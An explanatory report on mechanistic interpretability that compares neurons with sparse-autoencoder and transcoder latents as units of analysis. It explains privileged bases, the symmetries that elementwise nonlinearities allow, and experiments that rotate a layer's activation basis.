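# Neurons or learned latents: which basis shows what the parts of a neural network do?

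## What are neurons, bases, latents and functional roles?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by what happens in its parts, roughly as an engineer would explain an engine. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, divides the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. The second and third steps depend on which parts one picks in the first.

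The obvious candidates for the parts of a neural network are its neurons. Early researchers studied them one at a time, in the spirit of the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the single nerve cell as the working unit of the nervous system. But many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, and most of the field has moved to parts learned by training a second model on the network's activity. Some researchers have since returned to neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found that neurons scored in much the same range as the learned parts on standard tests. Understanding the dispute takes a little geometry and a close look at one kind of layer.

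### Activations, bases and rotations

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector. If a layer produces only two numbers, we can plot each input as a point on a plane. An input that yields 3 and 4 is three units to the right of the origin and four units up. The directions "right" and "up" form a basis, a set of directions we use to write the activations as coordinates.

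Axes in other directions would describe the point equally well. If we turn both axes anticlockwise by about 53 degrees, the first axis runs through the point, and the point's coordinates become 5 and 0. The point has not moved and is still 5 units from the origin. This is called a rotation, and it works the same way in a layer with thousands of coordinates.

We can also keep the old axes and add the slanted direction as a third. The same point then has many descriptions, such as 3 and 4 along the old axes, 5 along the slanted one, or a mixture of these. Three directions in a plane are too many for a basis, but interpretability researchers still use the word, often calling such a set an "overcomplete basis". The usual rule for choosing among the descriptions is to prefer the sparsest, the one with the fewest non-zero numbers.

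### Inside an MLP layer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons and processes each token's vector separately.

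Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer in a way that makes them easy to see. Neuron number i has two weight vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Given the input vector x, and leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The dot product kᵢ · x is large when x points along the key. The function f is an elementwise nonlinearity, meaning it acts on each coordinate separately. The neurons therefore form what researchers call a privileged basis, which the architecture treats differently from its rotations. The most common textbook choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result aᵢ is the neuron's activation, and it sets how much of the value vector goes into the sum.

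Geva and colleagues tried this reading on a 16-layer model with 1,024 numbers in each token's vector and 4,096 neurons in each layer. For a sample of neurons, they collected the texts with the highest activations and asked graduate students to look for patterns. One neuron in the top layer responded to text about television shows. To see how the neurons affected the output, the researchers multiplied each value vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. For one neuron in layer 15, "part" scored highest, and it was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most (for example, "owing in large part"). Such close matches were rare. In the upper layers, the highest-scoring token matched the next token of the text that activated the neuron most for up to 3.5% of neurons. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but agreement was close to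 zero in the lower layers, so this shortcut for finding a neuron's effect fails for much of the network.

Current models mostly use a gated version of the layer, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). A gated neuron has two vectors on its input side. Write gᵢ for the dot product of x with the gate vector, and uᵢ for its dot product with the linear input vector. Then

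aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ) × uᵢ

and the output is again Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU: it multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the number. This form, SwiGLU, went into the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts; Google's Gemma models use a close variant.

With gating, a single neuron can either add or subtract its value vector. When g = 4 and u = 3, the activation is about 11.8 and the neuron adds the vector. When g = 4 and u = −3, the activation is about −11.8 and the neuron subtracts it. When g = −4 and u = 3, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is only about −0.2. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron whose gate vector represents "a verb comes next" and whose linear input vector represents the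 word "review". The neuron strengthens existing evidence for or against "review" if the context calls for a verb, and does very little otherwise.

### Three places to look

Papers that compare "neurons" with something else do not always take their numbers from the same place in the transformer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out the possibilities. The residual stream is the running total that each token's vector accumulates on its way up the stack:

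new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

Every layer takes its input from this total and adds its output to it. The MLP's hidden activations are the numbers aᵢ, taken after the nonlinearity and the gate but before they are multiplied by the value vectors. The MLP output is the sum Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the residual stream and the MLP output have 1,024 coordinates each, and the hidden activations have 4,096.

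Only the hidden activations of an MLP are neurons. A coordinate of the MLP's output mixes contributions from every active neuron in the layer, and no elementwise nonlinearity distinguishes it from other directions. Yet earlier comparisons used MLP outputs as the neuron baseline. When Arora and colleagues looked for circuits (small sets of connected units that account for a behaviour) behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits they built from hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those they built from MLP outputs. A poor result for "neurons" in the earlier comparisons may therefore reflect the use of MLP outputs.

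### Learned dictionaries

The alternative to neurons is a learned dictionary, a sparse model that researchers train on a trained network's activations to rewrite them as a few active units out of many. Each unit is a latent, though many papers call it a "feature". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer "feature" in *Circuit Tracing* because it suggests a computational role. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use "latent" in *Gemma Scope 2* to distinguish the learned direction from what it may or may not capture. This report also uses "latent", which is safer here, and keeps "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents.

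The oldest of the dictionaries in common use is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs activations from themselves. Let h be an activation vector from any one of the three places. Latent j has an encoder vector eⱼ, a decoder vector dⱼ and a constant bⱼ, and

zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · h + bⱼ)

h ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + c

where zⱼ is the latent's activation and c a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to make two quantities small at once, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the total activity of the latents. The penalty is the rule for choosing among descriptions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs in this way on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents. Newer designs impose sparsity more directly. A TopK dictionary keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and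 a JumpReLU dictionary does the same to every latent that falls below a threshold of its own.

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it, for MLP input x and MLP output y, as

zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + bⱼ)

y ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + c

and train it on the same two quantities, except that the error is now the distance from y. Their reason for wanting it was practical. An SAE latent below an MLP layer influences a latent above it only by way of all the neurons in between, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder takes the place of those neurons. What one latent contributes directly to a later one is then its activation, which depends on the text, times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector, which is the same for every text.

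Apart from the constants, this is the plain MLP formula over again, with encoder vectors for keys and decoder vectors for values. Ye and colleagues make the same point about SAEs and concede that it is somewhat obvious. It also runs the other way. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, keep only the k most active neurons on each token and observe that the layer has become a narrow transcoder, one that nobody had to train. Such thresholded neurons make a fairer opponent for latents than the full layer does, since both sides then have few active units. (Because a gated neuron can be active with either sign, Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two units.)

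The remaining member of the family, the cross-layer transcoder, drops the assumption that a latent belongs to one layer's output. Each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, m, but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The output of the MLP at layer ℓ is then a sum over all latents at or below it:

y(ℓ) ≈ Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} Σⱼ zⱼ(m) dⱼ(m→ℓ)

A computation that the network repeats or extends over several layers can in this way show up as one latent.

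| Units | Example | What their weighted sum gives | Number of units | Active on one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of a plain MLP | Geva and colleagues | the layer's output, exactly | 4,096 per layer | 10–50% |
| SAE latents | McDougall and colleagues | the activations they started from, approximately | about 16,000 to 1 million | about 10–150 |
| Transcoder latents | McDougall and colleagues | one MLP layer's output, approximately | about 16,000 to 256,000 | about 10–150 |
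| Cross-layer transcoder latents | Ameisen and colleagues | the MLP outputs of several layers, approximately | 300,000 to 30 million over all layers | on the order of 100 |

The word "approximately" in that table matters because neurons and latents got their weights from different training. Neurons got theirs when the network learned to predict text, and the network computes with them. Latents got theirs afterwards, from training for imitation and sparsity. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token changed on half of their test prompts. A latent's role in the network may therefore be doubtful even when its role in the dictionary is clear.

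### What counts as a role

The functional role of a unit (a neuron or a latent) consists of what it responds to and what its activity causes later in the network. Considering only one of these can mislead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that activates on sentences about business and financial competition. Those sentences alone would suggest the label "competition", but amplifying the unit turned the model towards war. Together, these observations suggest a unit for war in a figurative sense, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

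Before we say that a unit has a clear role, then, we have to ask at least three questions: whether it responds to only one thing, whether changing it has the effect we would expect from its description, and whether other units share its role.

To test whether a description captures what a unit responds to, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give it to a language model, which writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce the higher average activation. This is a lenient standard, since a unit could respond to other things as well and still pass. To test whether the description captures the unit's effect, they force the unit's activation up while the model under study continues some open-ended prompts, and do the same with two randomly chosen units. Another model then chooses which of the three batches of text fits the description,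 and guessing would be right a third of the time.

The answers about response and effect can differ. Descriptions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues drew from a unit's most activating texts did better on response, while descriptions drawn from its outputs did better on effect, by margins of up to 15–30%. An earlier paper, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), examined explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, including the roughly 0.6% that GPT-4 rated best. These explanations predicted when a neuron fires with a precision of 0.64 (about a third of the predicted activations did not occur) and a recall of 0.50 (half of the real activations were not predicted). When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons played a causal part in the concepts named.

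To tell whether a role belongs to one unit alone, we have to compare the unit with its neighbours. We can silence it and see whether the effect survives, or search for other units with nearly the same input and output vectors. A neuron's role is often not clearly its own, because so many neurons act at once. Geva and colleagues found that in every layer, the top prediction from the neurons' summed output differed from every single neuron's top prediction on at least about 68% of inputs.

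A unit's role can be unclear for two reasons. The unit may have several roles, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. For example, Bricken and colleagues report a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Alternatively, several units may share one role, so no single unit shows it clearly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes representations that spread across many neurons, attention heads and even layers.

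Both can happen at once, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose French text pushes a layer's activations in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and computer code pushes them in the direction (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron responds to both, so it is polysemantic, and the response to French is spread over the two neurons. Rotating the axes by the same 53 degrees as before gives each property its own axis. If the layer also represents recipes, no rotation can separate all three properties, because a plane has only two axes at right angles. Their directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. A dictionary with three latents could still give each property its own direction, if training finds those directions rather than three others that reconstruct the activations about as well.

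## Why does an elementwise nonlinearity single out the neurons?

Consider first a network without any nonlinearity. Its hidden layer computes h = Wx and the next layer computes y = Vh, where W and V are matrices of weights. We can rotate the hidden layer by replacing W with RW, where R is a rotation, and then cancel the rotation by replacing V with VR⁻¹:

y = (VR⁻¹)(RW)x = VWx

The output stays the same for every input. If one coordinate of the old hidden layer responded to French text, the new layer may spread that response over all its coordinates, and we can't tell from the network's behaviour which version is right. The same cancellation works if R is any invertible matrix, not just a rotation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, recount that Raghu and colleagues therefore treated two layers as equivalent whenever an invertible matrix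 turns one into the other. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such changes affect training, even if they don't alter the finished function.

Now suppose a ReLU follows the hidden layer, and an input gives two neurons the values z = (0, −1) before the ReLU. The ReLU turns this into (0, 0). If we first rotate z by 45 degrees anticlockwise, it becomes about (0.71, −0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). No matrix can convert (0, 0) into (0.71, 0), because multiplying a zero vector by any matrix gives zero.

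Adding constants to the next layer does not help, because the rotation can destroy information. For example, the original layer maps the inputs (−1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71) to different outputs, (0, 0) and (0, 0.71). The rotation turns these inputs into (−0.71, −0.71) and (−1, 0), and ReLU then outputs (0, 0) for both, so no later layer can tell them apart.

Neurons are called a privileged basis because, if we rotate the nonlinearity's input away from their axes, the weights on either side cannot in general compensate. This property of the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes, but does not guarantee that they will.

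### Which changes can the next layer undo?

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which changes are harmless. For a nonlinearity σ, they collect every invertible matrix A that has an invertible partner B such that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z

For some invertible matrices A, applying A before the nonlinearity σ has the same effect as applying an invertible matrix B after it, and the next layer can cancel B. These matrices A form the intertwiner group of σ.

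For almost any σ that is not a straight line, the group is very small. To see why, differentiate row i of the equation with respect to zⱼ:

σ′(aᵢ₁z₁ + aᵢ₂z₂ + …) × aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ × σ′(zⱼ)

We choose a j for which aᵢⱼ is not zero, and hold zⱼ at a value where the slope σ′(zⱼ) is not zero. The right-hand side is then constant. If row i had a second non-zero entry, say aᵢₖ, we could vary zₖ to move the sum on the left through every possible value. The slope of σ would then have to be the same everywhere, so σ would be a straight line, which contradicts its being nonlinear. Each row of A therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, and because A is invertible, these entries fall in different columns. So A can reorder the neurons and rescale each one, but it cannot mix them.

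Rescaling by λ is possible only when σ(λz) is the same multiple of σ(z) for every number z. For ReLU, every positive λ works, since ReLU(λz) = λ × ReLU(z), and no negative λ does. The sigmoid equals ½ at z = 0 whatever λ is, so the multiple would have to be 1, which leaves only λ = 1. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also rules out rescaling. For example, doubling the input from 1 to 2 multiplies its output by about 2.3, while doubling it from −1 to −2 multiplies the output by about 0.3.

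| Function on each coordinate | Changes that the next layer can undo |
|---|---|
| Identity (no nonlinearity) | any invertible matrix |
| Power zᵈ, with d of 2 or more | reordering, and scaling each neuron by any non-zero number |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | reordering, and scaling each neuron by a positive number |
| Gaussian bump | reordering, and flipping signs |
| Sigmoid, GELU | reordering only |

For ReLU, we can also work out where the neuron axes are from the symmetries alone. Theorem 3.3 in the paper by Godfrey and colleagues first states that ReLU's group consists of exactly those matrices that send the set of positive neuron axes to itself. It then states that if every matrix in the group sends the same finite set of rays (half-lines from the origin) to itself, every ray in that set lies along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction. To see why, suppose the set contained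 a slanted ray, such as the one through (0.6, 0.8). Matrices in the group can stretch the first coordinate by any positive factor, and each factor gives a different ray, through (1.2, 0.8), (1.8, 0.8) and so on. The set would have to contain all of these rays, so it could not be finite.

The second part depends on the freedom to rescale. GELU and the sigmoid allow only reorderings, and a layer has finitely many of these, so every ray belongs to a finite set that the group preserves. These nonlinearities still rule out rotations, but we cannot identify the axes from the group in the same way. In practice, GELU is not far from ReLU. For normally distributed inputs and a large scaling factor λ, the root-mean-square difference between GELU(λz) and λ × GELU(z) is about 0.127λ.

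### What a gated layer allows

The theorem covers functions of one number per neuron, but a gated neuron's activation, Swish(gᵢ) × uᵢ, depends on two, so gated neurons must be treated separately.

Reordering the neurons leaves the output unchanged as long as each neuron's gate vector, linear input vector and value vector move together. We can also multiply a neuron's linear input vector by any non-zero number c, which multiplies its activation by c, and then divide its value vector by c to restore the output. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves both results and notes that c may be negative. A plain ReLU or GELU neuron does not allow a negative factor, because its nonlinearity acts on the number whose sign would flip.

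The gate vector cannot be rescaled in this way, since Swish(λg) is not a multiple of Swish(g) unless λ is 1. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) points out that the two input vectors cannot be swapped either. With g = 4 and u = −3 the activation is about −11.8, but with g = −3 and u = 4 it is about −0.6.

It remains to check whether we could mix two gated neurons. Suppose we replaced u₁ with 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂, and let the new gate value g₁′ be any mixture of g₁ and g₂. The new activation is

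a₁′ = Swish(g₁′) × (0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂)

The original layer computes Swish(g₁) × u₁ and Swish(g₂) × u₂. If a fixed combination of these equals a₁′, the factor multiplying u₁ can depend only on g₁, and the factor multiplying u₂ only on g₂. But both factors are multiples of Swish(g₁′), so Swish(g₁′) would have to depend only on g₁ and also only on g₂. It would then be constant, which Swish is not. Gated neurons therefore cannot be mixed, just as plain ones cannot.

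In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in a practical problem. One fine-tuning method multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned factor, which an engineer may want to fold into the neuron's input weights. This works for every factor with SwiGLU, for factors of zero or more with ReLU, and only for factors of 0 and 1 with GELU.

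A gated neuron's axis is special, but the sign and size of its activation are arbitrary. A neuron with activation 5 on some text could instead have activation −5 or 500, with a compensating change in its value vector. This matters for thresholded neurons because a ranking by activation alone depends on that arbitrary scale. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's value vector removes this dependence.

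### Special to the computation, but not necessarily to the meaning

The argument so far depends only on the shape of σ, not on the weights. It therefore holds equally well for a network with random weights, whose neurons respond to nothing in particular, and it cannot show that a trained neuron has one meaning. Godfrey and colleagues suggest only that the theorem might justify studying individual neurons, and they test this idea with rotation experiments, which the next section describes.

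The argument also covers only half of a neuron's role, because it concerns how the layer computes its activations and not how later layers use them. Later layers receive the sum Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, and they can read off 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ as easily as a₁ alone if the value vectors point in suitable directions. Nothing about how later layers use the activations therefore favours one feature per neuron. The sum also loses information about the activations. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, 4,096 activations feed into an output of 1,024 numbers, so the activations can change along at least 3,072 independent directions without affecting the output.

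There is a further difficulty. We might hope that once we settle on the neuron basis, the function that the network computes determines what its neurons are. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that it does not. They study networks with one hidden layer and catalogue their parameter symmetries, the changes to the weights that leave the function exactly as it was. Besides reordering and rescaling, these include:

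- Duplication. Two copies of a neuron with value vectors 0.3v and 0.7v do the work of one neuron with value vector v. So do two copies with 5v and −4v.
- Cancellation. Two neurons with the same key and opposite value vectors contribute nothing between them, though both are active.
- Exchanges within a group. These depend on the algebra of the nonlinearity. For ReLU, they come from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

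The exchanges are the most troubling for anyone who wants to label neurons. Take three neurons whose inputs are z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂, with output weights 1, 1 and −1. The identity gives

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁ + z₂) = ReLU(−z₁) + ReLU(−z₂) − ReLU(−z₁ − z₂)

With z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −2, for example, both sides equal 1. The two networks compute the same function, yet every neuron on the right is active on exactly the inputs where its counterpart on the left is inactive. If the first neuron on the left responds to French, its counterpart on the right responds to everything except French. The function bends along three different lines and each neuron can supply only one, so none of the neurons is redundant.

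Every symmetry, however complicated, changes the hidden activations through some combination of three operations and their inverses: adding a neuron's response, duplicating one and rescaling one. Theiss and colleagues show how much these operations can change a representation, using networks that compute XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They describe each hidden layer by the dot products between its activation vectors for every pair of inputs, a common way to compare representations. The tables of dot products could be almost uncorrelated for two networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated for networks that computed different functions. Deeper networks can change in even more ways without computing a different function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes cases in which the line where a first-layer neuron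 switches on can be shifted, and a change in the second layer's constants compensates exactly.

In a ReLU network, the function still fixes the lines (or, with more inputs, the hyperplanes) along which it bends, and at least one neuron must switch on or off at each of them. It leaves open how many neurons share a line, on which side they fire and how strongly. Training narrows the choice further, because common methods such as weight decay favour small weights. Theiss and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute the function makes the table of dot products unique. This choice removes cancelling neurons, which increase the total weight without changing the function. It can leave duplicates, because one ReLU neuron and two weaker copies that add up to it can have the same sum of squared weights and the same dot products.

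Networks trained from different random starting points also differ by more than the order and scale of their neurons. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another and trained a small connecting layer between them. The combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals when the connecting layer could be any linear map, but it lost accuracy when that layer could only reorder and rescale neurons. The loss was less than 10% at all but one of the layers they tried. The symmetries of reordering and rescaling therefore account for much, but far from all, of the variation between networks.

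### The residual stream has no such basis

The neuron argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, because every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. If we rotate the whole stream, we can put the reverse rotation into each reading matrix and the rotation into each writing matrix, and the network will compute the same function. Sweeney shows that the neurons' activations also stay identical. The output of an MLP layer goes directly into the stream, so its coordinates are just as arbitrary, which makes MLP outputs a poor substitute for neurons.

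Most current models normalise the stream's vector before each layer reads it. They divide the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change, and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains do single out the coordinates. Sweeney proves that if we keep them as separate parameters and no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, the only harmless rotations are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs. But if we absorb the gains into the reading matrices, every rotation is harmless again.

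In practice, though, some residual coordinates stand out. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers certain coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, saw the same thing in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20–60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, the coordinates of each token's vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the vectors.

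They tested possible causes of the heavy tails one by one. Replacing the normalisation with a version that no rotation affects did not remove them. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates, but rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails moved from the stream to the coordinates in which the layers compute. When every read and write had its own rotation, the tails almost vanished. Both models learned as well as the original, so a transformer does not need the alignment to work.

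That left the optimiser, Adam, as the most likely cause. Adam divides the update to each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which makes its path depend on the axes. If the first gradient for two weights is (0.6, 0.8), Adam moves both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). In rotated axes where the same gradient is (1, 0), it moves along the gradient. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases. Kornblith and colleagues' objection that a rotation may affect training even when it leaves the function unchanged applies here.

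Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam is the cause, but a later experiment supports them. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduces the outlying coordinates in a model with 12 million parameters and reports that they disappear when stochastic gradient descent replaces Adam. Muon, a newer optimiser that processes each weight matrix as a whole, offers another test. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, shows that rotating the coordinates changes how Adam's rule behaves, though reordering them does not. Muon's rule is unaffected by rotation, so it should produce less alignment. The evidence so far is limited. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with each optimiser on eight tasks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly higher on two and about equal on two. Training from scratch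 would be a better test, because fine-tuning starts from a finished model.

Training can give the residual stream preferred coordinates, but we can still rotate a trained stream without changing what the network does. Rotating the neurons just before their nonlinearity does change what the network does.

### Do activations gather around the privileged directions?

Adam also complicates the evidence about neurons, because it favours whatever axes the weights use, which in an MLP are the neuron axes. If activations line up with neurons in an Adam-trained network, we cannot tell whether the nonlinearity or the optimiser caused this.

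In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) separates the two by designing activation functions that apply tanh along a chosen set of directions instead of along the neuron axes. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer, on MNIST and CIFAR images. The training used gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation or regularisation, so that only the activation function could favour particular directions. In one network, the middle layer had 24 neurons and the function acted along 48 other directions.

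The method rotates a cone through the plane defined by two of the chosen directions. At each angle, Bird measures the share of activation vectors that fall inside the cone (in the main example, those within about 26 degrees of its centre). Repeating this for every pair of directions shows whether the share rises and falls as the cone passes the chosen directions. Bird used no activation function just before the middle layer, because it could have shaped the vectors directly and made the result trivial.

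In untrained networks the counts were low. After training they rose and fell with the chosen directions, and there was no alignment with the neuron axes when the function favoured other directions. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity causes activations to align with its own axes, and that they align with standard neurons only because standard functions act on each neuron separately. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) extends the idea to activation functions that treat all directions alike, so that a layer no longer has distinct neurons.

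The attraction was uneven, however. In some planes the cone contained around 90% of the data at its peak, but in many others it contained almost none. The networks were also very small and used an unusual activation function, which makes them very different from a language model with gated layers. Bird grants that clustering across a whole dataset only suggests that single directions stand for single concepts. When Bird looked at human-interpretable subsets of the images separately, some directions did respond to one kind of image, but a cluster around an axis can also contain several unrelated kinds.

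## Do units become harder to interpret when the basis is rotated?

If training makes features line up with neurons, neurons should be easier to interpret than other directions in the same layer. We can test this by rotating a layer's activations at random and examining the new coordinates the same way we would examine neurons. Two well-known comparisons of neurons with random directions, both on image classifiers from the 2010s, reached opposite conclusions.

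### Top images and concept counts

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the held-out images that most activated individual neurons in a trained network. They did the same for random directions, ranking images by the dot product of the direction with the layer's activation vector. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, an early deep classifier of photographs, the top images also had features in common for both neurons and random directions. They concluded that neurons are no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations.

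Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human eye with a count. They used AlexNet too, this time trained to recognise scenes. In a convolutional network like AlexNet, each unit applies the same weights at every position of the image, so its activations form a map, and researchers treat such a unit as a neuron. Bau and colleagues compared these maps with a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then scored the neuron against each concept:

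score = area where both the neuron and the concept are present ÷ area where at least one of them is

A neuron counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. A layer's total is the number of different concepts its neurons detect.

"Network Dissection" (2017) counted the distinct visual concepts that individual neurons detected in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. A random rotation of the layer's 256 neurons reduced the count by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it less, and the count fell further as the angle grew. The drop does not reflect a loss of accuracy, because the next layer can cancel a rotation applied after the activation function.

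Both findings can be true, because they rest on different measures. Suppose one neuron responds to lamps, with activations up to 10, and another to bicycle wheels, with activations up to 6. A direction that gives both neurons a weight of 0.71 reaches about 7 on lamps and about 4 on wheels. Its top ten images may all show lamps, so a person looking at them would call it a lamp detector. Network dissection uses many more of its activations, and some of these fall on wheels. Suppose the lamp neuron's strongest activations cover 1,000 pixels, of which 100 lie on lamps, and lamps cover 1,000 pixels in all. The neuron scores 100/1,900, or about 0.05, and passes. If half of the mixed direction's strongest activations fall on wheels, its score for lamps is only 50/1,950, or about 0.03, and it fails. A random direction in conv5 mixes all 256 neurons rather than two.

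A more general reason the top images looked coherent is probably that a trained network tends to give similar images similar activation vectors. Images that lie far out in any one direction are then likely to resemble each other, even if the network doesn't use that direction. Szegedy and colleagues were therefore right that the space as a whole carries the information, but their test could hardly have shown that neurons are special.

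Network dissection has weaknesses. Its threshold score of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. The method also misses any concept not on its list. When Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the neurons of conv5, the raters agreed on an interpretation for 194 of the 256. They found the automatic label apt for 71% of those, compared with 91% for labels that people had written. But the list and the threshold were the same before and after the rotation, so they are unlikely to have caused the 80% drop.

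### What happens without the ReLU

We can't tell from the drop in AlexNet whether the nonlinearity caused it. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by applying network dissection to three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was ResNet-50, a stack of blocks that each add their output to a running total, much as the layers of a transformer do. Unlike a transformer, ResNet-50 then applies a ReLU to the total. The second was a version of ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU, which still reached an accuracy of 76.1%. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at this point.

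If the ReLU makes the axes special, rotation should make units harder to interpret only in the ordinary ResNet-50. As the rotation grew, the share of interpretable units fell in the ordinary ResNet-50, stayed level in the version without the ReLU, and rose in ConvNeXt. This is the most direct evidence that the nonlinearity makes neurons easier to interpret than rotated units, and it suggests that Bau and colleagues' result holds only for layers with a suitable activation function.

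The two models without the ReLU complicate this explanation, because they had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, including random ones. The alignment of features with particular directions does not explain that difference, so the ReLU must also affect interpretability in some other way. When few units are interpretable to begin with, rotation also cannot lower the count by much, which could make the line look flatter than it otherwise would.

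The rise in ConvNeXt is also odd. If no direction in a layer is special, rotation should leave the count roughly unchanged. A rise means that the original coordinates give a lower count than random ones, which the lack of a nonlinearity does not predict. Godfrey and colleagues found a similar rise inside the blocks of their modified ResNet-50 and called it surprising. Bird's autoencoders isolate the cause better, but they mainly show where activations cluster, not how many concepts they match.

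### Can later layers undo a rotation?

In the experiments above, the rotation changed only how researchers read a layer's activations. A rotation just before the nonlinearity changes what the layer computes, and so changes the input to later layers.

Godfrey and colleagues started with a small five-layer network that classified the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 with about 87% accuracy. They multiplied one layer's weights and constants by a random matrix, froze that layer and everything below it, and trained the remaining layers for another 50 passes through the data, as many as in the original training. The matrix was a rotation in some runs. In others it came from ReLU's intertwiner group, so it only reordered the neurons and rescaled them by positive factors. The network lost much more accuracy after a rotation than after reordering and rescaling, so freezing and retraining alone don't explain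 the loss.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested a network of the same type that had reached 92%. They rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained the rest, then did the same with the second layer, and so on upward. The error grew with each step, and was about as high as when they left the same layers at their random starting weights and trained only the layers above. Rotating just one layer also raised the error considerably, and more so in deeper layers.

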